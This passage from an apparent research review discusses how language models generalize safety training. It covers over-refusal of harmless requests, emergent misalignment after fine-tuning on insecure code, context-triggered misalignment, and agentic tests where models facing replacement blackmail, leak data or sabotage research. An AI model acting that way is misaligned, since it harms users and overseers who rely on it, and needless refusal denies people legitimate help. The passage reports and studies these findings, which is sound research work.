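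Although the shortfall nearly disappeared, the largest SmolLM2 model still handled some conflicts poorly. On another set of dangerous requests, it preferred the refusal only 69% of the time, compared with almost 100% for the harmlessness model of the same size. It also preferred a refusal for nearly a third of the harmless questions in XSTest.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal, in which an assistant refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, is the side effect of harmlessness training that users notice most. Bai and colleagues traced their early models' excessive caution to how easily a refusal gets a high harmlessness score. A model only has to recognise a provocative request and write something like "I can't answer that", whereas a helpful answer takes much more skill. As training continued, harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data,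 while helpfulness scores stayed within the ordinary range.

In Bai and colleagues' data, annotators marked the more harmful answer in each pair. This showed the models what to avoid but gave them little chance to learn what a good response to a harmful request would be. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They proposed collecting comparisons in which annotators choose the best possible response.

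Over-refusal may also affect some people more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the data, and "American" and "old" more often in the helpfulness half. They trained three older language models on the data and found that exaggerated caution differed between demographic groups. This looks more like a learned response to certain words than a single tradeoff between help and harm, which wouldn't produce that difference unless the model also treated the mention of a group as a sign of danger.

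Current models do much better on the tests that first exposed the problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, including 5,914 harmless requests from over-refusal tests. The researchers gave each prompt to six models and counted a refusal only when two judges from different model families agreed. The older over-refusal collections were close to saturated, leaving little room to distinguish between current models. But those prompts have been public for years, and developers may have trained on them or on others like them. Good scores could reflect a more accurate sense of harm, a better principle, or practice on similar prompts.

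Over-refusal is harder to measure in specialised subjects, where harmless and dangerous requests may share most of their vocabulary. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 models from American, European and Asian developers on biological research. It builds harmless prompts from a database of human drug targets and riskier ones from pathogen-linked proteins in a protein database. Its researchers say that developers now compete by claiming each new model refuses fewer legitimate requests, but that no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. They also warn that ranking models by refusal rate alone gives the wrong order, because a low rate could mean either that a model distinguishes legitimate research from dangerous requests well or that it answers everything.

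### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models learned mainly to decide whether to comply or refuse. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 to respond in three ways. It was trained to answer harmless requests directly and, when no part of a request is safe, to refuse, give a reason and suggest alternatives. For requests between these two, it was trained to give a *safe completion*, which offers general guidance without the details that would make it dangerous. When asked the fireworks question from the first section, GPT-5 declined to give currents or resistances. It referred the user to the relevant safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to write a checklist for the supplier and a circuit template without numbers.

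The written policy changed too. Under the old one, a request for advice on wrongdoing was enough to trigger a refusal. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls meaningful facilitation. For example, a model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give instructions. If a user openly states a plan to hurt people, the model should withhold even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

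The reward multiplies helpfulness by safety, but the formula may matter less than what counts as helpful. Yuan and colleagues give credit for *indirect* helpfulness, such as a clear explanation or a safer alternative, as well as for doing what the user asked. Suppose, with invented scores, that a full answer rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and a safe completion 0.6 and 1. The products are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.60. A weighted sum with the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.62, 0.46 and 0.76. The safe completion scores highest under both formulas. Without that option, which is more helpful than a refusal and just as safe, the full answer would score highest under both.

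To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. The versions differed only in whether safety training used refusals or safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, though those models differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. In the controlled pair, the model trained with safe completions gave safer answers to dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe answers to plainly benign or malicious ones. In both comparisons, the safe-completion model's failures were less severe and its safe answers were more helpful.

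The two models' helpfulness scores are not fully comparable, because Yuan and colleagues averaged only the answers that a grader had judged safe. This avoids rewarding dangerous help, but the two averages then cover different sets of answers. If one model gives detailed but unsafe answers where the other gives moderate, safe ones, the first model's most detailed answers are left out of its average. A prompted reasoning model did much of the grading, although human reviewers also checked the results.

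Later research has mostly gone in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain their refusals and suggest alternatives. Its own method makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Shifts in the Pareto frontier

Of all the models a developer could train, those on the *Pareto frontier* cannot improve in either helpfulness or harmlessness without getting worse in the other. Changing the weight given to each objective in training moves a model along the frontier, so a more cautious model becomes less helpful. Safe completions and the larger SmolLM2 models improved on one measure without getting worse on the other, so in these cases the frontier itself seems to have moved.

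A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness may have stopped trading one objective against the other and learned a principle that serves both. For example, a model that refuses only when its answer would materially help someone do harm should refuse fewer harmless requests and assist with fewer harmful ones than a model that refuses in response to alarming words.

But the frontier can also move while the exchange rate stays the same. Suppose a model estimates the harm in each request, with some error, and refuses when the estimate passes a threshold. Its estimates for harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, with the threshold halfway between them. If the centres of the curves are one standard deviation apart, the model wrongly refuses 31% of harmless requests and wrongly answers 31% of harmful ones. If a more capable model separates them by two standard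 deviations, both errors fall to 16%. The more capable model judges harm more accurately, but it still gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight and has learned no new principle. The SmolLM2 results fit this description well, because the researchers trained every size on the same comparisons with the same objective.

Better data can reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without a more capable model. If annotators never see a good alternative to refusing, the most harmless answer in the data will usually be unhelpful, and any model trained on it will appear to face a harsh tradeoff. Adding better answers reduces the conflict whether the model follows a principle, weighs two scores, or has merely learned an extra style of response for delicate subjects.

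OpenAI's controlled pair of models shared an architecture and pretraining, so greater capability can't be the main cause of the improvement. The comparison doesn't show whether a better rule or better examples caused it, because safe-completion training supplied both a new policy for the model to reason about and new answers and rewards that followed that policy. The test prompts also covered the same broad subjects as the safety training, including crime, sexual content and private data. A model that had learned the principle of meaningful facilitation should apply it where it never practised safe completions, such as when it works as an agent and has to decide how much of a doubtful task to carry out.

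## Narrow fine-tuning: how far a lesson spreads

Researchers can test more directly how far training generalizes by teaching a model one narrow behaviour and then asking it about something else. The effect should spread to other topics if models learn general rules, but stay close to the training examples if they learn a patchwork of habits.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues taught models to write insecure code. Some of the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

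### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the answer didn't mention it. Afterwards the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, or argued for eradicating humanity.

The best-known figure is that about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, but that comes from eight questions the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

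Two control datasets helped to show what caused the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the second dataset did not cause broad misalignment because an assistant could write that code without malicious intent.

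The result of the teaching control did not fully hold for a newer model. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they surrounded the same questions with a note about preparing class materials, like the notes in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the original model, the figure was only 0.3%.

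Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, as Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). Anyone explaining the result now already knows it, so an explanation should be judged mainly by whether it predicts new results.

The effect also varies widely between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both training runs on insecure code. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. Training on reckless medical advice had a significant effect on all 12, although many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which are much closer to medicine than to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested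 eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility.

### General and narrow solutions

Soligo and colleagues investigated whether a model can learn to give harmful advice on a single subject, such as medicine, and why it doesn't do so by default. Their argument has five steps:

1. They fine-tuned a model on harmful advice about one subject, and it became misaligned on others too.
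2. They mixed in good advice on other subjects, but this did not confine the lesson.
3. They added a penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the same measure that limits drift in reinforcement learning. The model then learned the harmful advice without becoming broadly misaligned, so a narrow solution does exist.
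4. They compared the two solutions. For a parameter change of a given size, the general solution had a lower loss on the training examples. It also kept more of its performance when they perturbed the parameters.
5. They removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, which drifted back to the general solution.

Suppose, for illustration, that the general solution needs a parameter change of size 1 to fit the harmful advice, while the narrow one needs a change of size 2. Weight decay penalises the square of the size, so the narrow solution incurs four times the penalty for the same fit. Even without weight decay, gradient descent also tends toward the general solution, because it makes the fastest progress where a small change lowers the loss a lot.

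The difference probably arises because the narrow solution contains an extra condition. The rule "give harmful advice" fits every medical example. Adding "if the question is about medicine" doesn't improve the fit, and it requires the model to represent the boundary between medical questions and others.

This is the most direct evidence for the general-rule account, because the researchers could compare how efficiently two actual solutions fit the same examples. The compression argument usually compares hypothetical rules whose lengths nobody can measure in a real model. The result also counts against Ngo's value concretization in this setting, since narrow data produced a broad change.

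However, the size of a parameter change does not measure description length, because a small change can have a large effect if it activates something built in pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking one such structure throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. The general solution may therefore need only a small parameter change only because the model already had most of it, which is what Donoway and colleagues call eliciting an ability instead of teaching one.

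Mixing in good examples seems to work better when they are chosen carefully. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) added randomly chosen harmless conversations to the harmful data, which only partly prevented misalignment from spreading and made the answers less coherent. They got better results with examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than the aligned model did. The model still learned the narrow harmful task but mostly stayed aligned elsewhere. Training on such examples discourages general misalignment, whereas aligned and misaligned models predict many ordinary conversations about equally well.

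Kaczér and colleagues also penalized drift from the original model, but they measured the drift on the harmful examples. The penalty stopped the spread but also kept the model from learning the narrow task. Soligo and colleagues measured drift in other domains, so their model could still change its answers about medicine.

### Would a shifted weight spread too?

A broad effect doesn't by itself rule out a fixed tradeoff, because a lower weight on harmlessness could change answers on any subject. But that lower weight would matter only when the more harmful answer is also the more helpful one.

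Shifting weight between helpfulness and harmlessness would not explain why a model writes insecure code that nobody asked for. Suppose, with invented scores, that secure code rates 0.9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while the flawed code rates 0.8 and 0.2. The secure code has the higher weighted total under any positive weights, and even if harmlessness counts for nothing. The flawed code has the higher total only if the weight on harmlessness is negative, and below −0.125 times the weight on helpfulness. A model with those weights would give up some helpfulness in order to cause harm, which is a new objective that it would be misleading to call a rebalancing of the old ones.

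One comparison by Betley and colleagues comes close to testing an ordinary shift in the weights between objectives. They fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, which is roughly what a lower weight on harmlessness would produce. This copy accepted harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code model did, but was far less likely to give hostile answers to ordinary questions.

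A negative weight would explain the hostile answers, but it should also make models rarely refuse dangerous requests. Domingues and colleagues measured refusals alongside eight kinds of misbehaviour, using 3,202 test items and excluding those on the same subject as the fine-tuning. Averaged over the datasets, the change in refusal rate ranged from a fall of 6.3 percentage points in one model to a rise of 3.8 in another. These averages could hide larger changes on individual datasets.

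Deception rose more consistently. In Gemma-4-31B, which barely changed on most other measures, the deception rate rose by 42.5% of the distance between its original value and 100%, as a rise from 60% to 77% would. The models already scored between 46% and 70% on deception before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning increased an existing behaviour.

Some training data that cause emergent misalignment involve neither helpfulness nor harmlessness. In 2025 Anders Woodruff found that fine-tuning on unpopular aesthetic preferences could produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) uses the same data and gives the example of a model that says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. That answer is harmless and as helpful as any other answer to a question about musical taste, so nothing in it would lead training to change the weight on either objective.

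A single weight should also make different kinds of misbehaviour rise and fall together. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had given the same share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. The largest difference within each pair had a median of 0.28, four times what sampling error would produce. However, many of the pairs involved different base models, which could have judged harm differently before fine-tuning.

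A single general rule such as "be harmful" explains these profiles no better, because it should also produce much the same mixture each time. Earlier research at OpenAI found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. Each dataset may teach its own broad rule or change a different set of habits.

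### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, in which a model's answers change most on prompts that resemble the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they ran it on the training prompts and on 822 user questions that could have a harmful answer. They measured how far the model's internal representation of each question was from its average representation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers to the questions for harmfulness.

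The closer a question was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The correlation for individual questions is probably weaker, because the researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the network layer where the correlation was strongest. In the three advice datasets, the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, which gave the model more room to say something harmful.

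The format of the data matters too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Across the datasets and models they tested, changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. When they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the tokens. A general rule about harm shouldn't depend on the format of the data or on random tokens in the question.

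But similarity between prompts can't be the whole explanation. The secure and insecure datasets contain the same requests, so every test question is equally similar to both, yet only the insecure answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Similarity helps predict where a lesson will spread, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should make a model hostile towards people.

Dubiński and colleagues show that the spread can depend strongly on context. They fine-tuned models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and the models looked safe on the standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

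| Model and share of insecure code | Standard questions | Same questions in code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The same pattern appeared with recipes. When 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

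The stakes of a question about making money quickly are the same whether or not the model answers with a Python string, so neither a single rule about harm nor a fixed tradeoff between objectives would produce such different answers in the two formats. The models also learned more than a narrow habit of writing bad code, because the format triggered misaligned answers on many subjects. They seem to have learned a broad lesson and a condition for when it applies.

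Compression could explain the condition. When every example is harmful, an exception for other contexts takes extra bits to encode and doesn't improve predictions. Once the data include ordinary conversations, the exception improves predictions enough to justify the extra bits, and the shortest exception may depend on a superficial feature such as formatting. It is unclear why mixing in good data confined the lesson to certain contexts here but not for Soligo and colleagues. In either case, developers who test a model only on ordinary questions could miss the lesson.

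### Training length and forgetting

Fine-tuning might also damage a model's earlier safety training without teaching it any new rule. Networks often lose some of what they have learned when they train on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that lost its safety training would fall back towards the behaviour it had after pretraining, and it could look as if fine-tuning had taught it to be harmful in general.

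Some evidence supports this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it, even after controlling for size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. Both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated answers made the models broadly misaligned, though the highest-rated had a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models' scores on each question with those of their pretrained versions. The average correlation was about 0.3, so the pretrained model's tendencies account for only a small part of the pattern.

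If forgetting were the main cause, secure code should do nearly as much damage as insecure code. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on each type of code and reported these average alignment scores out of 100:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
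| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't lower the scores of the two GPT models. It lowered Qwen3-235B's scores about a third as much as insecure code did, and Qwen3.5-397B's about 15% as much. Forgetting may therefore contribute to the effect in some models, but the content of the answers matters much more.

How much a model trains on the narrow data also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, to see whether any run could learn the advice equally well but stay better aligned elsewhere. On 320 questions about harm, the largest such advantage was only about two points out of 100. This experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but it agrees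 with Soligo and colleagues' finding that training doesn't reach the narrow solution by default.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the claim that the general solution is easier. Schreiber and Goldstein checked models throughout training on insecure code. In the seven runs that ended in emergent misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before they became detectably misaligned. If the general solution were easier from the start, it should have appeared along with the task or before it.

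One possible explanation is that a model first learns something narrow and then moves towards the more efficient general solution as training continues, much as the narrow model did after Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty. Another is that misalignment began earlier but was too weak to detect. The sequence was different for models trained on medical advice, which became misaligned after learning an average of only 39% of the task.

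Stopping training early prevented detectable misalignment in five of the seven code runs while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. But when Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. On the same test, DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than a copy trained on secure code. Qwen3-235B may therefore have learned the broad lesson well before this showed in its answers to ordinary questions.

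### Loss of stable characters

Under Anthropic's persona selection model, fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws may shift the Assistant towards a malicious or subversive character from the pretraining text, because an assistant that slips flaws into a user's code resembles such a character more than a competent helper. The Assistant would then answer unrelated questions as that character would. This is a more specific version of the general-rule account, in which the rule is to act as a certain kind of person would. It fits the teaching control well, because an honest teacher would also write vulnerable code when a class needed it.

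Li and colleagues object that a fine-tuned model doesn't behave like one playing an evil character. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance from the training data was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the models varied widely. Under the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 in Gemma-3-27B and −0.66 in Olmo-3.1-32B, which is almost the same as Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning. The objection therefore holds for some models but not for Olmo.

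Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They asked models to play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning on insecure code and 73% of the time after. Its repeated answers as the same person also became less consistent.

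The researchers found no detectable loss of general knowledge on a multiple-choice test, and the insecure-code version of GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly on a simple task with the same response format. A broad loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the changes.

Training on secure code also caused much of the instability. It raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings to 48%. On a separate personality questionnaire, it reduced the consistency of the model's repeated answers by 57%, compared with 77% for insecure code. Yet GPT-4o's alignment score rose slightly. A model can evidently lose much of its consistency in playing characters without becoming hostile, so the collapse that Costa and Vicente describe may accompany emergent misalignment without causing it.

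## Training on the reasons: which principle a model takes from its examples

It is hard to tell which principle a model learned from insecure code, because nobody chose the candidate principles beforehand. The model's hostile answers could come from malice, from indifference to users, or from a character with both traits. In a cleaner experiment, researchers first choose several principles, train a model on examples that fit all of them, and then test it on new cases where the principles imply different answers.

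### One set of examples, several principles

Suppose an assistant's training examples show it preferring cream cheese to Brie and making similar choices. It could learn to prefer affordable things, American things, or only those particular cheeses. All three principles predict the examples equally well, so according to the compression argument, they differ only in how many bits the model needs to encode them, which depends on what it already knows.

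Suppose, with invented numbers, that "prefer affordable things" and "prefer American things" each take 20 bits to describe, so neither has an advantage. The model then reads so much about affordability that the first takes only 5 bits. Given the same examples as before, a Bayesian learner that halves a principle's probability for every extra bit will now assign the first about 33,000 (2^15) times the probability of the second.

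The same ambiguity arises for a model with fixed weights. Suppose it scores each cheese by a × affordability + b × American origin, and every preferred cheese in training scores one unit higher than its rival on both features. The examples then determine only the sum a + b. The model could put all the weight on affordability, all of it on origin, or half on each. Tests on new subjects can show how the weight is split, but a model that follows one rule will behave much like one that puts nearly all its weight on one feature.

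### Two reasons for the same cheese preferences

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, under Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a developer's document describing how a model should behave. Both versions contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by a preference for American culture. For each version, the researchers produced a varied set of synthetic documents discussing it and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on them. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese.

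The two models generalized differently. The model trained on text about affordability preferred cheaper and more accessible items in subjects such as art, transport and fashion. The model trained on text about American values took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results are averages over four training runs.

Models that had read the documents but received only general instruction training, without the cheese conversations, expressed the values less strongly on new subjects, so the documents don't account for the whole effect. The cheese conversations couldn't show which of the two values the model should have, but they were evidence that it should have one of them. They may also have taught the model to act on a value it had only read about.

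*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) looked for a similar spread without any explanatory text. One model learned to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. On nine political questions, both gave more varied answers than the original model, but their answers were similar to each other's, and fine-tuning gave neither a clear political leaning. This is only a weak contrast with the cheese result, because a favourite team is poor evidence of anyone's politics and the examples may have contained no principle to find. Emergent misalignment also shows that a lesson can spread widely without an explanation.

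### From conversations to an agent's decisions

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a safety problem. In their test, a model handles a company's email and reads messages indicating that it may soon be replaced. It can prevent this by leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. But the fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges, with no tools and no threat hidden in a long series of messages.

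The spec for this experiment gave reasons for accepting replacement. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
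| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of examples the models needed. After midtraining on 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed only about a fortieth as many fine-tuning examples to match the results of fine-tuning alone. But Qwen3-32B came close to zero harmful actions on this test without the documents when the researchers increased the fine-tuning set to as many as 80,000 examples, provided that the examples included written reasoning.

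The spec and the test also covered the same subject. The documents had already discussed how a model should think about its own replacement, so the models had to apply that guidance in a new setting but didn't have to discover it. This generalization is still useful, but it requires much less than working out a principle of harmlessness from a set of refusals.

In the discussion under *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader asked whether it matters when a model reads the documents. If it reads them before it has a concept of itself, it may learn that it is the AI they describe. A model that already has such a concept might instead learn that its developers want it to display certain traits, and act as if it had them. A commenter, apparently one of the researchers, agreed that midtraining should normally come before instruction training, but said that the agentic tests had used models that were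 already instruction-trained. The concern therefore applies more to the safety result than to the cheese result.

### Explained values or more rules

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 relies more on explained values than on rules, partly because of how models generalize. In Li and colleagues' summary, a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in a situation the rule doesn't cover, while a model that knows only the rule will struggle. The constitution's example of professional help, from the first section, gives a second reason: training on a narrow rule can teach a model a broader and worse one.

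Both reasons depend on something close to the general-rule account. On that account, a model will learn some principle from its rules even if no one explains them, so developers should supply the right one. On the fixed-tradeoff account, an explanation would matter only if it changed the model's estimates of help and harm or the weights it gives them.

One argument for writing more rules instead of explaining values is that explicit rules cover more situations, and values may be too vague to determine what a model should do in an unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. The second and third were the same length, and the amount of training text was the same for all three.

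Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions in the agentic tests. They differed more in how often the models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful action, which Li and colleagues call policy misuse:

| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explained values | 2% | 0% |

The amount of text can't explain this difference. Learning a rule's purpose presumably makes it harder for a model to argue that the rule doesn't apply. But subrules also helped, and a model that had learned only separate habits would also improve if its training covered more cases.

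Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons helped much less. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that again shared five rules. One gave no reason for the rules, and another said they applied because the constitution assigned them. In the third, four rules followed from the fifth, which was to favour America. For example, the model should avoid serious harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

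The models learned these reasons well enough to repeat them. When the researchers asked the models about their choices, the one with assigned rules cited its constitution and the one with the American rationale cited benefits to America. But the reasons made little difference on tests of misalignment, honesty and capability, before or after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. After that training, all three models argued their way around the rule against harm about equally often.

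The two results may be compatible. A reason helps with a new case only if it supports the right answer in that case, and national advantage is a poor guide to whether a particular request is harmful. Li and colleagues wrote a substantial explanation for each rule, which could guide a model more directly. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. But their result shows that a model can learn a reason and cite it without behaving any better.

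### Demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) describes related experiments on the company's own models. Nearly all the harmlessness data used to train Claude 4 came from chats in which the model had no tools, and Anthropic's researchers now think this left a gap. In an agentic test, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour thus seems to have depended on the AI's name, which should not matter under a general rule about harm.

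The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, each giving the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They trained the model on about 10,000 answers in which it declined the unethical option. They then generated answers with added instructions asking the model to think about honesty, established rules and its own uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training. The model still declined in every example, but it now explained its ethical reasons more often.

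In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Attacks are coming faster than his staff can handle, but an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers. Claude declines to choose a threshold on its own, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible actions immediately while people approve the larger ones.

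The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the right action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
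| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Both sets of demonstrations taught the same action in much the same situations, so a model that adjusted its weights based only on the actions should have changed by a similar amount in each case. The difference must come from the rest of the answer. A fixed-tradeoff account could still explain the difference if the reasoning taught the model to notice harm it had overlooked, and the model then weighed that harm as before.

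Anthropic's reward model apparently had a similar weakness. Selecting demonstrations by its scores gave even worse results than the simple filter for good actions. The researchers suspect that its scores were a poor measure of appropriate behaviour in this setting. A tradeoff learned from chat would be of little use to an agent if the scores for help and harm were wrong.

The advice data provide better evidence of a broad lesson because they look so different from the tests. They matched the result of the 85-million-token set with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a wider automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. (Those two released models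 differ in other ways too.)

Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to follow the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The quality of the reasoning in the advice therefore mattered a great deal, and advice about dilemmas was not enough on its own.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to discuss ethics before acting. The reasoning in these datasets was part of the visible answer, and the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. A model that first writes out why blackmail is wrong is less likely to then commit it. That habit would improve results on all the agentic tests, even if the model had no single principle behind what it wrote.

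Superficial features of the training examples can also matter. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary harmful chat requests from reinforcement learning. The tools were no use for the task, and the requests themselves stayed the same. Training on this mixture still produced a small but significant improvement on the agentic tests. If the model had already learned a rule about harm that applied in every format, adding unused tools should not have helped. The tools may have prevented the model from treating the absence of tools as a condition for behaving well.

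### Rewarding good behaviour in one field

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reinforcement learning could teach broad good behaviour without documents about a model's values. They built training conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. The conversations covered twelve domains, from medicine and law to mathematics and creative writing. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on the robots to look brighter before important visitors tour in 50 minutes. This would mean updating the software on all 620 robots. A good answer suggests a workaround that leaves the software alone, or suggests updating only a few robots that are charging.

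These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The new model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests not used for training, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the new model did significantly worse on three.

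The researchers then restricted the added conversations to health. The resulting model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, significantly on 14 of them. On a test of impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score on Betley and colleagues' misalignment questions also rose, from 0.840 to 0.877, but this increase was too small to rule out chance. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without the health or science conversations improved on health tests.

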